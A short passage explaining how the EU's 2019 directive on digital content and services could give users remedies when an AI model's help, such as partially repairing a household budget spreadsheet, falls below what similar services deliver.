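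Another EU law, the 2019 directive on digital content and services, covers the quality of the help. A digital service must match its description and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect from services of the same type. The directive also covers many free services that users get in exchange for personal data. If a user complains that a continuing service fell short, the provider has to prove that it met the standard at the time. If it can't, the user may be entitled to a correction, a lower price or an end to the contract. The household with a half-repaired budget might have a claim, though few people would pursue one over a $20 plan.

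The directive's standard partly depends on what is normal. If one assistant repairs two of six formulas while its rivals repair all six, it clearly falls short. If every assistant repairs two, the provider can argue that users have no reason to expect more.
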